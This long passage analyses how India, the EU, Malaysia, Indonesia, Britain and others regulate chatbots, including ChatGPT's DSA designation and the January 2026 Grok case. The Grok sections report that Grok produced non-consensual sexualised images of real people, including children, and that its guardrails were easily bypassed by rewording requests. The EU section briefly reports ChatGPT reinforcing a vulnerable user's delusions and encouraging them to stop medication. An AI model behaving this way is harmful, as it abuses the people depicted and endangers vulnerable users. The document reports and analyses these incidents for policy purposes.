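The government cannot threaten to remove a company's legal protection for its chatbot's answers if the company has none. The company is already answerable for those answers under ordinary law, to the extent that courts treat it as their author. The threat matters to companies that also carry a lot of material from users. The four cases below adapt the hypothetical developer's activities, adding a social network and leaving open weights for later.

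| Activity | Is the company an intermediary? | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Social network with a built-in chatbot | Yes for users' posts, doubtful for the bot's answers | Protection for users' posts, which is worth a great deal |
| Stand-alone public chatbot | Arguable | Little for the answers, perhaps something for files and chats that users share |
| Model sold to other companies through an API | Probably not | Nothing directly |
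| Model used only by the company's own staff | Not for that use | Nothing |

A single failure could put Google's or Meta's protection for their other services at risk. The ministry told Parliament in 2024 that intermediaries that fail to observe the Rules "lose their safe harbour protection", which suggests that a fault in Gemini could expose YouTube to liability. A court might well confine the loss to the service or the item at fault. But no company would want to risk liability for everything that Indians upload to YouTube, and this probably gave the advisories more force than their legal status did.

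Tripathy expected the Rules to affect API developers through contracts, because platforms that use someone else's model would demand warranties, audits and indemnities from its developer. A developer outside the Rules would therefore bear some of the burden of complying with them.

### Synthetic media becomes a matter of law

The government published its non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now and favour existing statutes and voluntary measures. They also recognise that the definition of an intermediary needs clarifying for systems that generate content.

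The ministry moved faster on deepfakes. It published draft amendments to the IT Rules in October 2025, according to the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co. It notified the final version on 10 February 2026 and gave companies until 20 February to comply. It had already used the existing Rules against X in January, when it sent the company a notice over images made with X's chatbot Grok.

According to the legal news site Bar and Bench (2026), the amendments state that "information" in the Rules includes synthetically generated information, so the duties on unlawful content clearly apply to AI-made material. The amendments also shorten several deadlines. The hours in the table come from MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*.

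| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove content after a court or government order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove nudity, sexual content or morphed images after a complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve other complaints that ask for removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Remind users of the rules | At least once a year | At least once every three months |

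Services that let people create synthetic media must use reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful material, and must label the synthetic media they allow and attach traceable metadata to it. The German broadcaster DW reported that the labels must be permanent, so that nobody can suppress or remove them. Significant social media intermediaries must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the upload if it is synthetic, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners.

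Much of the marking clause of March 2024 thus became binding law within two years, but the permission requirement did not return. Hogan Lovells (2026), an international law firm, describes the duties to detect, block and label as covering synthetic audio-visual content, whereas the advisories also covered text. On that reading, Gemini's written answer about Modi would not need a label.

A three-hour deadline gives a platform little time to judge whether an order is lawful, so a company may find it safer to remove the item first and review the order afterward. The preventive duty matters more than the deadline for an image generator, because an offending picture may exist only in one user's account until the user shares it.

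The amendments do not settle who counts as an intermediary. According to ANI's summary, they require intermediaries to stop users from "creating, generating, modifying" unlawful synthetic material. This wording treats the user as the maker and the company as the supplier of a tool, which would bring image generators under the Rules. It would also help their operators claim section 79 protection, because the images would be the user's content. The government can't easily impose the duties on these companies while denying them the protection. A company that wants to avoid the duties can argue that its model makes the images, so it is not an intermediary, and that the ministry cannot widen the Act's definition by amending the Rules.

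### Making advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a fix for the other weakness of its 2024 advisories, their uncertain legal force. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) contains a new Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to follow any written instruction from the ministry about the duties in that part of the Rules, whether the ministry called it an order, a code of practice or an advisory. Compliance would count as part of due diligence under section 79. The public had until 14 April to comment.

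The amendments change more than the ministry suggested when it called them "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* points out that no rule had previously made safe harbour depend on following advisories, so platforms could contest one or delay acting on it without consequence. King Stubb & Kasiva, a law firm, describes earlier compliance as risk management by companies that had no legal obligation to comply.

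CCG, a technology law research centre in Delhi, argues that the draft goes beyond the Act because it exceeds the rule-making power Parliament delegated in section 87 and gives circulars the effect of rules without laying them before Parliament. CCG also expects companies to comply too readily, because they would risk losing their protection each time they disagreed with the ministry. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) called for the immediate withdrawal of the draft, and Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that platforms would have to follow a wide range of executive instructions to keep their protection.

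The draft would require each advisory to name its legal basis, specify whom it applies to and what they must do, and be consistent with the Act and the Rules. The letter of 1 March 2024 would have failed at least some of these tests. The ministry cited no provision for the permission and did not define the platforms it was addressing, and the permission is hard to call consistent with the Act, which never mentions it. To benefit from these requirements, however, a company would have to ignore the advisory, wait for someone to sue or prosecute it over a user's post, and then persuade a court that the advisory was invalid.

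The ministry does not appear to have brought the rule into force by early December 2026. An official said in August that it might notify the rule separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The government has also begun to question safe harbour. In September it challenged Meta's status as an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). In November officials told Business Standard that they were considering withdrawing the blanket protection from platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote posts, because such platforms have "an active role" in what happens to the content. Only messaging services that do not interfere with what users send would keep it.

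That change would require amending the Act, and the discussions are at an early stage. If Parliament agreed that ranking other people's posts is enough to lose the protection, a company whose model writes the content could hardly claim it. This would largely settle the question that Prasada left open.

The ministry continues to send advisories in the meantime. *Tell users about takedown notices* (Hindustan Times, 2 December 2026) reports one that calls on platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect their posts, including the alleged violation. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the Act. Critics of the draft rule might welcome it, but without the rule platforms remain fairly free to ignore the advisory.

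## The European Union: ChatGPT as a very large online search engine

EU platform law lets a company launch a chatbot without permission, and officials do not test its answers beforehand, as they do in China. The Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for services that are already large. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE) 22 months later, on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI then had four months before the extra duties applied. The Act has no category for software that writes its own answers, so the Commission had to fit ChatGPT into an existing one.

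### ChatGPT and the Act's categories

The Act covers three types of "intermediary service". Conduits transmit information, as internet access providers do, caching services keep temporary copies to speed up transmission, and hosting services store information that users provide. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' material public. The Act defines online search engines separately and classifies them as intermediary services, but does not specify which of the three types they are.

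The table paraphrases the definitions in Article 3, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). "Custom GPTs" are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can offer to others.

| Category | What the service must do | Parts of ChatGPT that fit | Parts that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Store information that a user provides and asks it to store | Saved prompts, uploaded files, instructions for custom GPTs | The answers |
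| Online platform | Store such information and, at the user's request, make it public | Custom GPTs that their makers list publicly | Ordinary conversations, including those shared only by link |
| Online search engine | Take a query, search in principle all websites, and return results in any format | Answers based on a web search | Answers the model writes from its training alone |

In *Between Search and Platform*, Toni Lorente and Kathrin Gardhouse argue that people who use ChatGPT's chat history are implicitly asking OpenAI to store their prompts. The argument is reasonable for saved conversations but weaker for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days although the user chose not to save them.

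OpenAI seems to accept that it hosts some content, since its help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. But under the text of that article published by the Council of the EU, a complaint should give the content's exact electronic location, such as a web address, and a private ChatGPT answer has no address that a stranger could open.

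Custom GPTs come closest to making ChatGPT an online platform, because any registered user can find and use the public ones. However, the definition of an online platform excludes public features that are minor and purely ancillary to another service, and custom GPTs arguably fit that description. OpenAI also publishes no EU user figure for custom GPTs, so the Commission could not easily have shown that they had enough users to be designated.

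### Crossing the threshold

The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission explains that platforms and search engines must update their published user figures at least every six months. The Commission normally relies on those figures, but the Act also lets it use other information.

| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
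|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

Search Engine Land reported the first two figures, Euronews (2025) the third and Search Engine Journal the fourth. The last is from OpenAI's help page. All of them count only people who use ChatGPT's search features, so the total number of Europeans who use ChatGPT must be higher.

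The Commission began its assessment in October 2025, when OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold, and took ten months to decide. In April 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials were still assessing the numbers, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Reuters first described ChatGPT as a possible platform, then corrected the story to call it a possible search engine. A Commission source later told Agence Europe, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can send users to a website on request. The source said the conclusion would have differed for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

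The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission had previously designated only two search engines, Google Search, with 364 million monthly users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. ChatGPT became the second largest of the three.

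### Is a written answer a search result?

The legal definition of an online search engine supports the Commission's position when ChatGPT searches the web. The definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, requires searches of "in principle, all websites" and results "in any format", which includes a written summary with links. Some publishers keep their pages out of ChatGPT's results, but "in principle" allows for that, and Google also indexes only a fraction of the web.

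The EU's AI Act supports the same reading. As an example of using AI to provide a search engine, its recital 119 gives a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer. The recital is not binding and is in a different law, but it shows that the same legislature thought the term could cover chatbots.

Before the decision, *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) made a broader case for designation. It argued that the Act regulates risk, so the Commission should ask what a service does for its users rather than how it is built. It noted that the Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to the word "provider" when it fined X in December 2025. It also cited research that people click through to publishers' sites 95.7 per cent less often from chatbots than from traditional search, which means a chatbot can affect the press even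 more than a list of links does.

The strongest textual objection to treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that the Act requires a search engine to be an intermediary service, and a system that composes its own answers is hardly an intermediary. Philipp Hacker and colleagues make a similar point about hosting. But Google Search doesn't fit neatly into any of the Act's three types of intermediary service, and nobody seriously doubts that the Act covers it. The objection is therefore more a sign of a flaw in the Act's drafting than a reason to exclude ChatGPT.

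Another objection concerns the rule for counting users. The Act counts people who submit a query and see information "indexed and presented" on the service's interface. ChatGPT's web search meets this test fairly easily, because OpenAI uses outside search providers that have indexes. Answers written without a search are much harder to include. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a trained model works like an index because its weights store facts from much of the web. This stretches the definition too far, since the Act refers to searching websites and a model does not search any when it answers from its training.

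Cost is the main practical argument against designation. The researchers on Verfassungsblog cite two estimates of the cost to a single large platform. The CCIA Research Center, which belongs to a technology industry association, estimates $150 million, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimates €260 million a year. The higher estimate comes to only about €1.40 a year per ChatGPT search user in the EU. The researchers also worry that such costs could discourage newcomers, though a newcomer does not bear them until it has 45 million users.

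### What the designation covers

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, but the reason it gave applies only when ChatGPT searches the web. *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* (Stan, 2026) cites an example from Politico in which the Act should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. The Act's heaviest duties could therefore cover one message in a conversation and not the next, depending on whether ChatGPT runs a search.

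Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a way to narrow the gap. They note that the Commission has designated mixed services before, such as Snapchat, which it designated for its social network but not its private messaging. But a designated company must assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they think ChatGPT's ordinary chat function may count as a related system. The Commission's announcement also mentions new powers to investigate "the functionalities behind these services" and any related system.

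The argument is convincing for the model itself, because the same model writes both kinds of answer. If it tends to invent facts about elections, OpenAI can hardly assess that risk in search answers alone. The argument is less convincing for harms from long conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse recount a New York Times investigation into a case where ChatGPT reinforced an emotionally vulnerable user's delusions and encouraged the user to stop taking prescribed medication. The Act lists harm to users' mental well-being among the risks to assess, but OpenAI could argue that such a conversation has nothing to do with search. Unless the Commission publishes guidance, the first test of the boundary will probably be a dispute over what OpenAI left out of its assessment.

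Designating ChatGPT as a platform would have had a different scope and raised the question of safe harbour. Stan overstates the effect in arguing that the platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability because platforms are hosts. The label would not have turned the model's answers into users' content, but OpenAI could have told a court that the Commission itself regarded ChatGPT as a carrier of other people's material.

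The search label makes that argument harder to make but doesn't rule it out. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are a kind of host, OpenAI can still claim a host's protection for part of the service, probably for what users type. But they doubt that protection designed for third-party content makes sense for a system that produces its own.

The EU has less need than India to settle whether safe harbour covers a given answer, because the Commission can fine a very large online search engine (VLOSE) for neglecting its duties either way.

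### The duties

Article 34 of the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires OpenAI to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' health. OpenAI must finish its first assessment by the date the duties begin and repeat it at least once a year.

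It must also assess those risks before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because AI companies update their models often and have little guidance. It is unclear whether a new model behind an unchanged search box counts as a new feature. China's rule on "important" updates leaves a similar gap. If each new model did count, the EU would have something close to a safety check before release, though the company would do the check itself and would not need to wait for approval.

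The other main duties follow from the assessment:

| Duty | What OpenAI must do | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds | A filter that blocks bad answers may also block good ones |
| Independent audit | Have an outside auditor check its compliance every year | Auditors have little experience of assessing written answers |
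| Data for researchers | Give vetted researchers access to data on systemic risks, and others access to public data | Most conversations are private, so little is public |
| Advertising | Publish a searchable record of the ads it shows | Ads appear next to answers that differ for every user |
| Compliance function | Set up a compliance team independent of its other operations | None specific to chatbots |

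The duty to keep a record of ads became relevant just before the designation, when OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the record must show who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.

Access to data could help outside scrutiny the most. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that is using its vetted researcher access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could now ask OpenAI how ChatGPT chooses its sources. But obtaining data can be slow. The German regulator had received eight applications for access by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land.

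The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports about €870 million in fines under the Act so far, from cases against X, Temu and AliExpress. The Temu case is the closest precedent, because the Commission fined the online marketplace €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings five months later and imposed the fine in May 2026. At that pace, a fine on OpenAI for a poor first assessment would come in the second half of 2028.

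### When the duties begin

Under Article 33 of the Act, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, OpenAI's duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision. If OpenAI received the decision on 31 August, that period ends on 31 December 2026. This is consistent with the Commission's announcement, which allows four months, "i.e. by January 2027", and with The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), which gives the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which is a month too early.

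The public will have to wait much longer to see the results. A company sends its reports to the Commission as soon as they are complete but has three months after receiving the audit report to publish them, as the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over!* explains. The first companies the Commission designated, in April 2023, had until 25 November 2024 to publish. If OpenAI takes the same 19 months, its first published risk assessment and audit would appear around the end of March 2028. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models they describe.

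### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has accepted the decision, at least in public. A spokesperson told The Irish Times that the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements. OpenAI does not appear to have challenged its designation in the EU courts, as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando did with theirs.

OpenAI has little reason to object to ChatGPT being called a search engine. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, Google must share search data with rivals. In July 2026 the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet that law's definition of an online search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. The Digital Markets Act is separate from the Digital Services Act, but OpenAI would be in an awkward position if it claimed the status under one and denied it under the other.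 The status could also become a burden, since Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission might eventually designate OpenAI a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which would bring further duties.

Since the decision, OpenAI has mainly published a figure of 185.6 million users. OpenAI says on its help page that the number covers "our online search features" and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. It therefore still reports on ChatGPT search rather than ChatGPT as a whole, which fits the narrow reading of the designation.

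### Overlap with the AI Act

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act as the developer of the models behind ChatGPT. The Digital Services Act applies to a service because of its audience, while the AI Act applies to a model because of what it is and can do. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other and could conflict.

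The Digital Services Act and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but with different meanings. In the Digital Services Act, it means harm to society from a very large service, such as illegal content or damage to elections, so it covers a chatbot that gives millions of people the wrong voting date. In the AI Act, it means dangers that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as the ability to break into computer networks.

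The legislators tried to prevent duplication in recital 118 of the AI Act. When a company builds a model into a designated search engine, the model falls under the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules, so authorities should presume that the company meets the matching duties in the AI Act unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI might cite this presumption to avoid assessing the same risk to elections twice. It should help little with the model's more dangerous capabilities, since the Digital Services Act was not written to deal with them.

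The presumption also depends on which product people use the model through. The public uses OpenAI's models through ChatGPT and through the products of companies that buy access to them. Only the use in ChatGPT is part of a designated search engine, so the AI Act's duties on the model would have to be met in full for its use in other companies' products.

### Chatbots that remain outside

The Commission has designated 28 services, and ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot among them. Google's Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude are not on the list, although both can search the web.

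Some AI assistants are already covered because they are part of a designated service. The Commission supervises Google's AI Overviews as part of Google Search, and it opened its case on Grok under X's designation as a platform. A stand-alone app needs 45 million monthly users of its own to be designated. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* reports separate figures for the company's search engine and its chatbot, Duck.ai. In June 2026 the search engine had about 22.2 million monthly users in the EU and Duck.ai had about 0.6 million, so neither is close to the threshold.

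A competitor that counted only people who use web search, as OpenAI does, could have 80 million users in the EU and still avoid designation by reporting fewer than 45 million. The Commission can question a company's method, and it warns in its supervision list that it has not endorsed the figures companies report. It will also designate a service for one feature, as it did with WhatsApp in January 2026 on the basis of 51.7 million users of Channels, which lets people broadcast messages to followers.

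A chatbot that never searches the web probably falls outside the search category, however popular it becomes. Few general-purpose assistants are likely to drop web search to escape the Act, because users want current information. Companion apps need web search less, so the EU's search category may not cover the services that China singled out in its 2026 measures.

A chatbot that works as a search engine must publish its user numbers and give authorities a point of contact, whatever its size. The Commission says that ChatGPT was already subject to the general duties before its designation.

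Designation as a search engine directly covers only one of the hypothetical developer's four activities, the public chatbot. A company that builds a search assistant on the developer's API counts its own users, and the developer does not add them to its total. A hundred such companies using the same model, with a million users each, could together reach more Europeans than Duck.ai and DuckDuckGo's search engine combined, but none would come near the threshold for designation.

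## What the regimes can enforce: the Grok case of January 2026

In January 2026 India, Malaysia, Britain, Indonesia, the Philippines and the European Union all acted against Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly under laws written for online platforms. Grok was producing sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, many of them on Musk's social network X, where it replies to users' posts. Because the product and the fault were the same everywhere, the differences in outcome came largely from the laws and how officials used them.

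### The incident

Musk launched Grok in 2023 and gave X's users access to it. In summer 2025 the company added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Around the end of that year, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. The Grok account on X made and shared the pictures, some of which showed children.

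AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of cases, and 81 per cent of those images showed women (Computer Weekly, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. This last figure matters most legally, because "sexualised" covers many pictures that are degrading but lawful in some countries.

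On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) reports that Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That position treats the user as the maker of the picture, as do the amendments India made a month later.

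### The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's communications ministry announced an inquiry on 7 January and blocked Grok three days later, making Indonesia the first country to do so. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the ministry relied on Article 9 of Regulation 5/2020, which requires operators to keep prohibited content out of their systems, and required X to explain the harm Grok was causing. X was already a registered operator, which may have helped the ministry find someone to summon but did not protect Grok from being blocked.

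On 1 February the ministry announced that it was restoring access on conditions. X had written to the minister, Meutya Hafid, saying it would strengthen technical safeguards, restrict some features, tighten its policies and their enforcement, and activate its procedures for handling incidents. Alexander Sabar, of the ministry, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatened to block Grok again if he found violations, ANTARA reported.

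Malaysia gave the companies slightly more warning. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices on 3 and 8 January and received replies on 7 and 9 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysia* (2026), the commission found that the replies relied largely on users reporting bad images and did not address risks in the system's design. It restricted access on 11 January and announced legal action against X and xAI two days later.

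The commission cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to send obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content over a network. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission announced commencement of legal action* (2026), the commission argued that the companies could be liable even for user-generated content, because they controlled the system's design, deployment and safeguards and had not complied with its removal notices. Musk takes the opposite view. A court judgment on the question would have been useful well beyond Malaysia, but the action does not appear to have produced one.

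The commission lifted the restriction on 23 January, after X met with officials and confirmed that it had put the necessary security measures in place, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026).

### Why Malaysia did not use its licence

Malaysia's licensing regime for social media played no direct part in the block because X was exempt. Since January 2025 the regime has applied to social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Online safety in Malaysia* (2026). At first such services had to apply for a licence. X told the commission that it had too few users to need one, and YouTube did not apply either, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MY govt to verify X's claims following social media license snub*. Newswav's *Malaysia to review minimum user threshold for mandatory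 social media licensing* (2026) reports that only TikTok, WeChat and Telegram obtained the licence.

Since 1 January 2026, Section 46A of the same Act has treated every service above the threshold as licensed, whether or not it applied. Malay Mail (2026) reports that companies need not submit any documents and that the status lasts until the authorities revoke it. This works more like designation in the EU than a conventional licence, except that the law applies the threshold automatically.

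The government still needed to know how many users a service had. On 22 January the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said that X was exempt from licensing because it had reported fewer than eight million users, and that the government would review the threshold, according to Bernama's *Social Media Licence* (2026). In March the threshold was still eight million, and X was not among the licensed platforms he named in The Star's *Major social media, messaging platforms now deemed licensed in Malaysia* (2026).

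A licence would have placed further duties on X under Malaysia's Online Safety Act 2025. When a user reports child sexual abuse material, a licensed service must immediately make it inaccessible while assessing the report, and must permanently remove it within an hour of confirming the report. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, the penalty for breaching the Act's main duties is up to 10 million ringgit, roughly 2.5 million dollars.

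But those deadlines start with a user's report, and the commission had just told X that user reports were not enough. The Sun Malaysia's *Govt reviews X licensing after Grok misuse* (2026) reports that officials had received only 17 complaints about Grok. The Act's broader duty to reduce users' exposure to harmful content would have been more useful. But even that duty concerns what people encounter on a service, and a picture can do harm before anyone other than the person who generated it sees it.

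Lowering the threshold would probably bring X under the licence, as the law firm expects. It might not cover the separate Grok app, which is neither a social network nor a messaging service. Fahmi acknowledged the difficulty when he called the case "hybrid".

### India and the Philippines

India's technology ministry sent X a notice on 2 January, giving it 72 hours to report what it had done about Grok and threatening the loss of safe harbour under section 79. X removed thousands of posts and closed hundreds of accounts, and India did not block the chatbot. Intermediary law is good at getting posts and accounts deleted. It punishes the people who asked for the pictures and takes down the copies, but it does not require the company to show that the model will refuse similar requests in future.

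The Philippines blocked Grok in mid-January and restored it about a week later, after xAI promised to change the image tool. Malaysia and Indonesia also lifted their sanctions in exchange for promises.

### The investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to reply. X replied on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation initially covered several duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, including the duties to assess the risk of illegal content before significantly changing a service, and to prevent and quickly remove such content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

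Ofcom had not made even a provisional finding by its last update, on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had set aside the duties that specifically protect children, to concentrate on illegal content and finish sooner.

Ofcom could investigate X because people share pictures there. In February, it said that the Act did not allow it to investigate the creation of illegal images on the stand-alone Grok service, and that it was considering only whether to examine xAI's age checks for pornography. The same request to the same model could therefore fall inside or outside the illegal content investigation, depending on whether the user typed it on X or in the stand-alone service.

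The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, using X's existing designation as a very large online platform. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X sent it a risk assessment beforehand. An official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to a press report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

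Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* reports that the Commission can impose interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes. The Commission does not appear to have imposed any, and the case was still undecided on 3 December. The Commission fined Temu 19 months after opening proceedings against it, and at that pace a decision on Grok would come in August 2027.

| Government | First formal step | Strongest measure | Result by early December 2026 |
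|---|---|---|---|
| India | Notice, 2 January | Threat to X's safe harbour | X removed posts and accounts |
| Malaysia | Notice, 3 January | Block after 8 days, lasting 12 | Lifted on X's assurances; no known judgment in the legal action |
| Britain | Letter, 5 January | Investigation after 7 days | Open; X fixed a separate fault in its age checks |
| Indonesia | Inquiry, 7 January | Block after 3 days, lasting 22 | Restored on X's written commitment |
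| Philippines | Mid-January | Block lasting about a week | Restored after xAI's undertaking |
| European Union | Formal case, 26 January | Investigation | Undecided |

Indonesia and Malaysia were faster because a ministry or regulator could order the block itself, before anyone had proved a breach. Ofcom has to apply to a court. Griffiths (2026), who is in charge of online safety at Ofcom, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can apply only while a service is still in breach. X announced its fix three days after Ofcom opened the investigation, so Ofcom would have needed evidence that the fix had failed. An interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order companies to take interim action in urgent cases, which would bring Britain somewhat closer to the Indonesian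 and Malaysian approach.

The slower procedure also protects users and the company. X's users in Britain kept their access while Ofcom gathered evidence, and the company can answer any provisional findings before the regulator decides. A minister who can block a chatbot in three days over abusive images could use the same power against one that gives unwelcome answers about the government. Indonesia's rule on public order is broad enough to allow that. But people whose photographs users had altered needed help in January, and a ruling in 2027 will do little for them.

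### What changed in Grok

X changed the product at least twice in January. It first limited the tool to paying subscribers, which Berry notes did little to solve the problem, according to critics. A subscription may make a user easier to identify, but it also turns the tool into a paid feature. By 15 January X had told Ofcom or the public that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this was illegal.

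That condition made the fix depend on local criminal law. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February. A company that follows the condition literally has to work out, country by country, whether the law covers creating such an image or only sharing it.

It is hard to say which government caused the changes. By 15 January X had received demands from India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Britain, and a lot of bad publicity. xAI introduced the subscription limit before any state had blocked Grok. The blocks probably added pressure, but the timing does not prove they had more effect than the threat of British fines.

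Independent tests suggest that the fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters who tried Grok after X announced the new measures found that it still generated sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects had not consented (cited in The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

Malaysia's commission did not say which measures X had taken, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Sabar promised that Indonesia would keep verifying X's measures, but the ministry does not appear to have published any results or reimposed the block.

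Ofcom found that some X accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could still open pornographic posts, and X changed its systems to fix this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation. Although the regulator had the powers and staff to examine X's systems, its clearest result in nine months concerned an ordinary age gate. Platform law suits this kind of check well because an inspector can test whether an unverified account can open a post. Testing a model takes many attempts, because a model that refuses one request may agree to a differently worded one.

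Chew Han Ei, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, said in an interview that Grok's guardrails were "easy to bypass" and called this a design weakness (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*).

### What a block can reach

A state usually blocks a service by ordering internet providers not to connect users to the service's addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by sending the user's traffic through another country, so the local provider sees only a connection to the VPN. People who badly want to make abusive pictures are probably more willing to use one than people who use a chatbot for homework. A block may still stop casual misuse, which can produce many pictures when each takes only one sentence to make.

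Grok was also hard to block because it worked inside X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but not X as a whole. Internet providers can block Grok's own website and app, but traffic between users and X is encrypted, so they cannot pick out messages to the chatbot. A government must therefore either block all of X or rely on X to switch Grok off for users in the country. Malaysia described its measure as a restriction on the Grok application "on the X platform", but only X could fully carry out that restriction.

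This limited the blocks where they mattered most, because the Grok account on X could publish its pictures to strangers, whereas a picture made in the app might stay on one person's phone. Blocking all of X would have been more effective against the abuse, but much harder to justify to the many people who use it for news and conversation.

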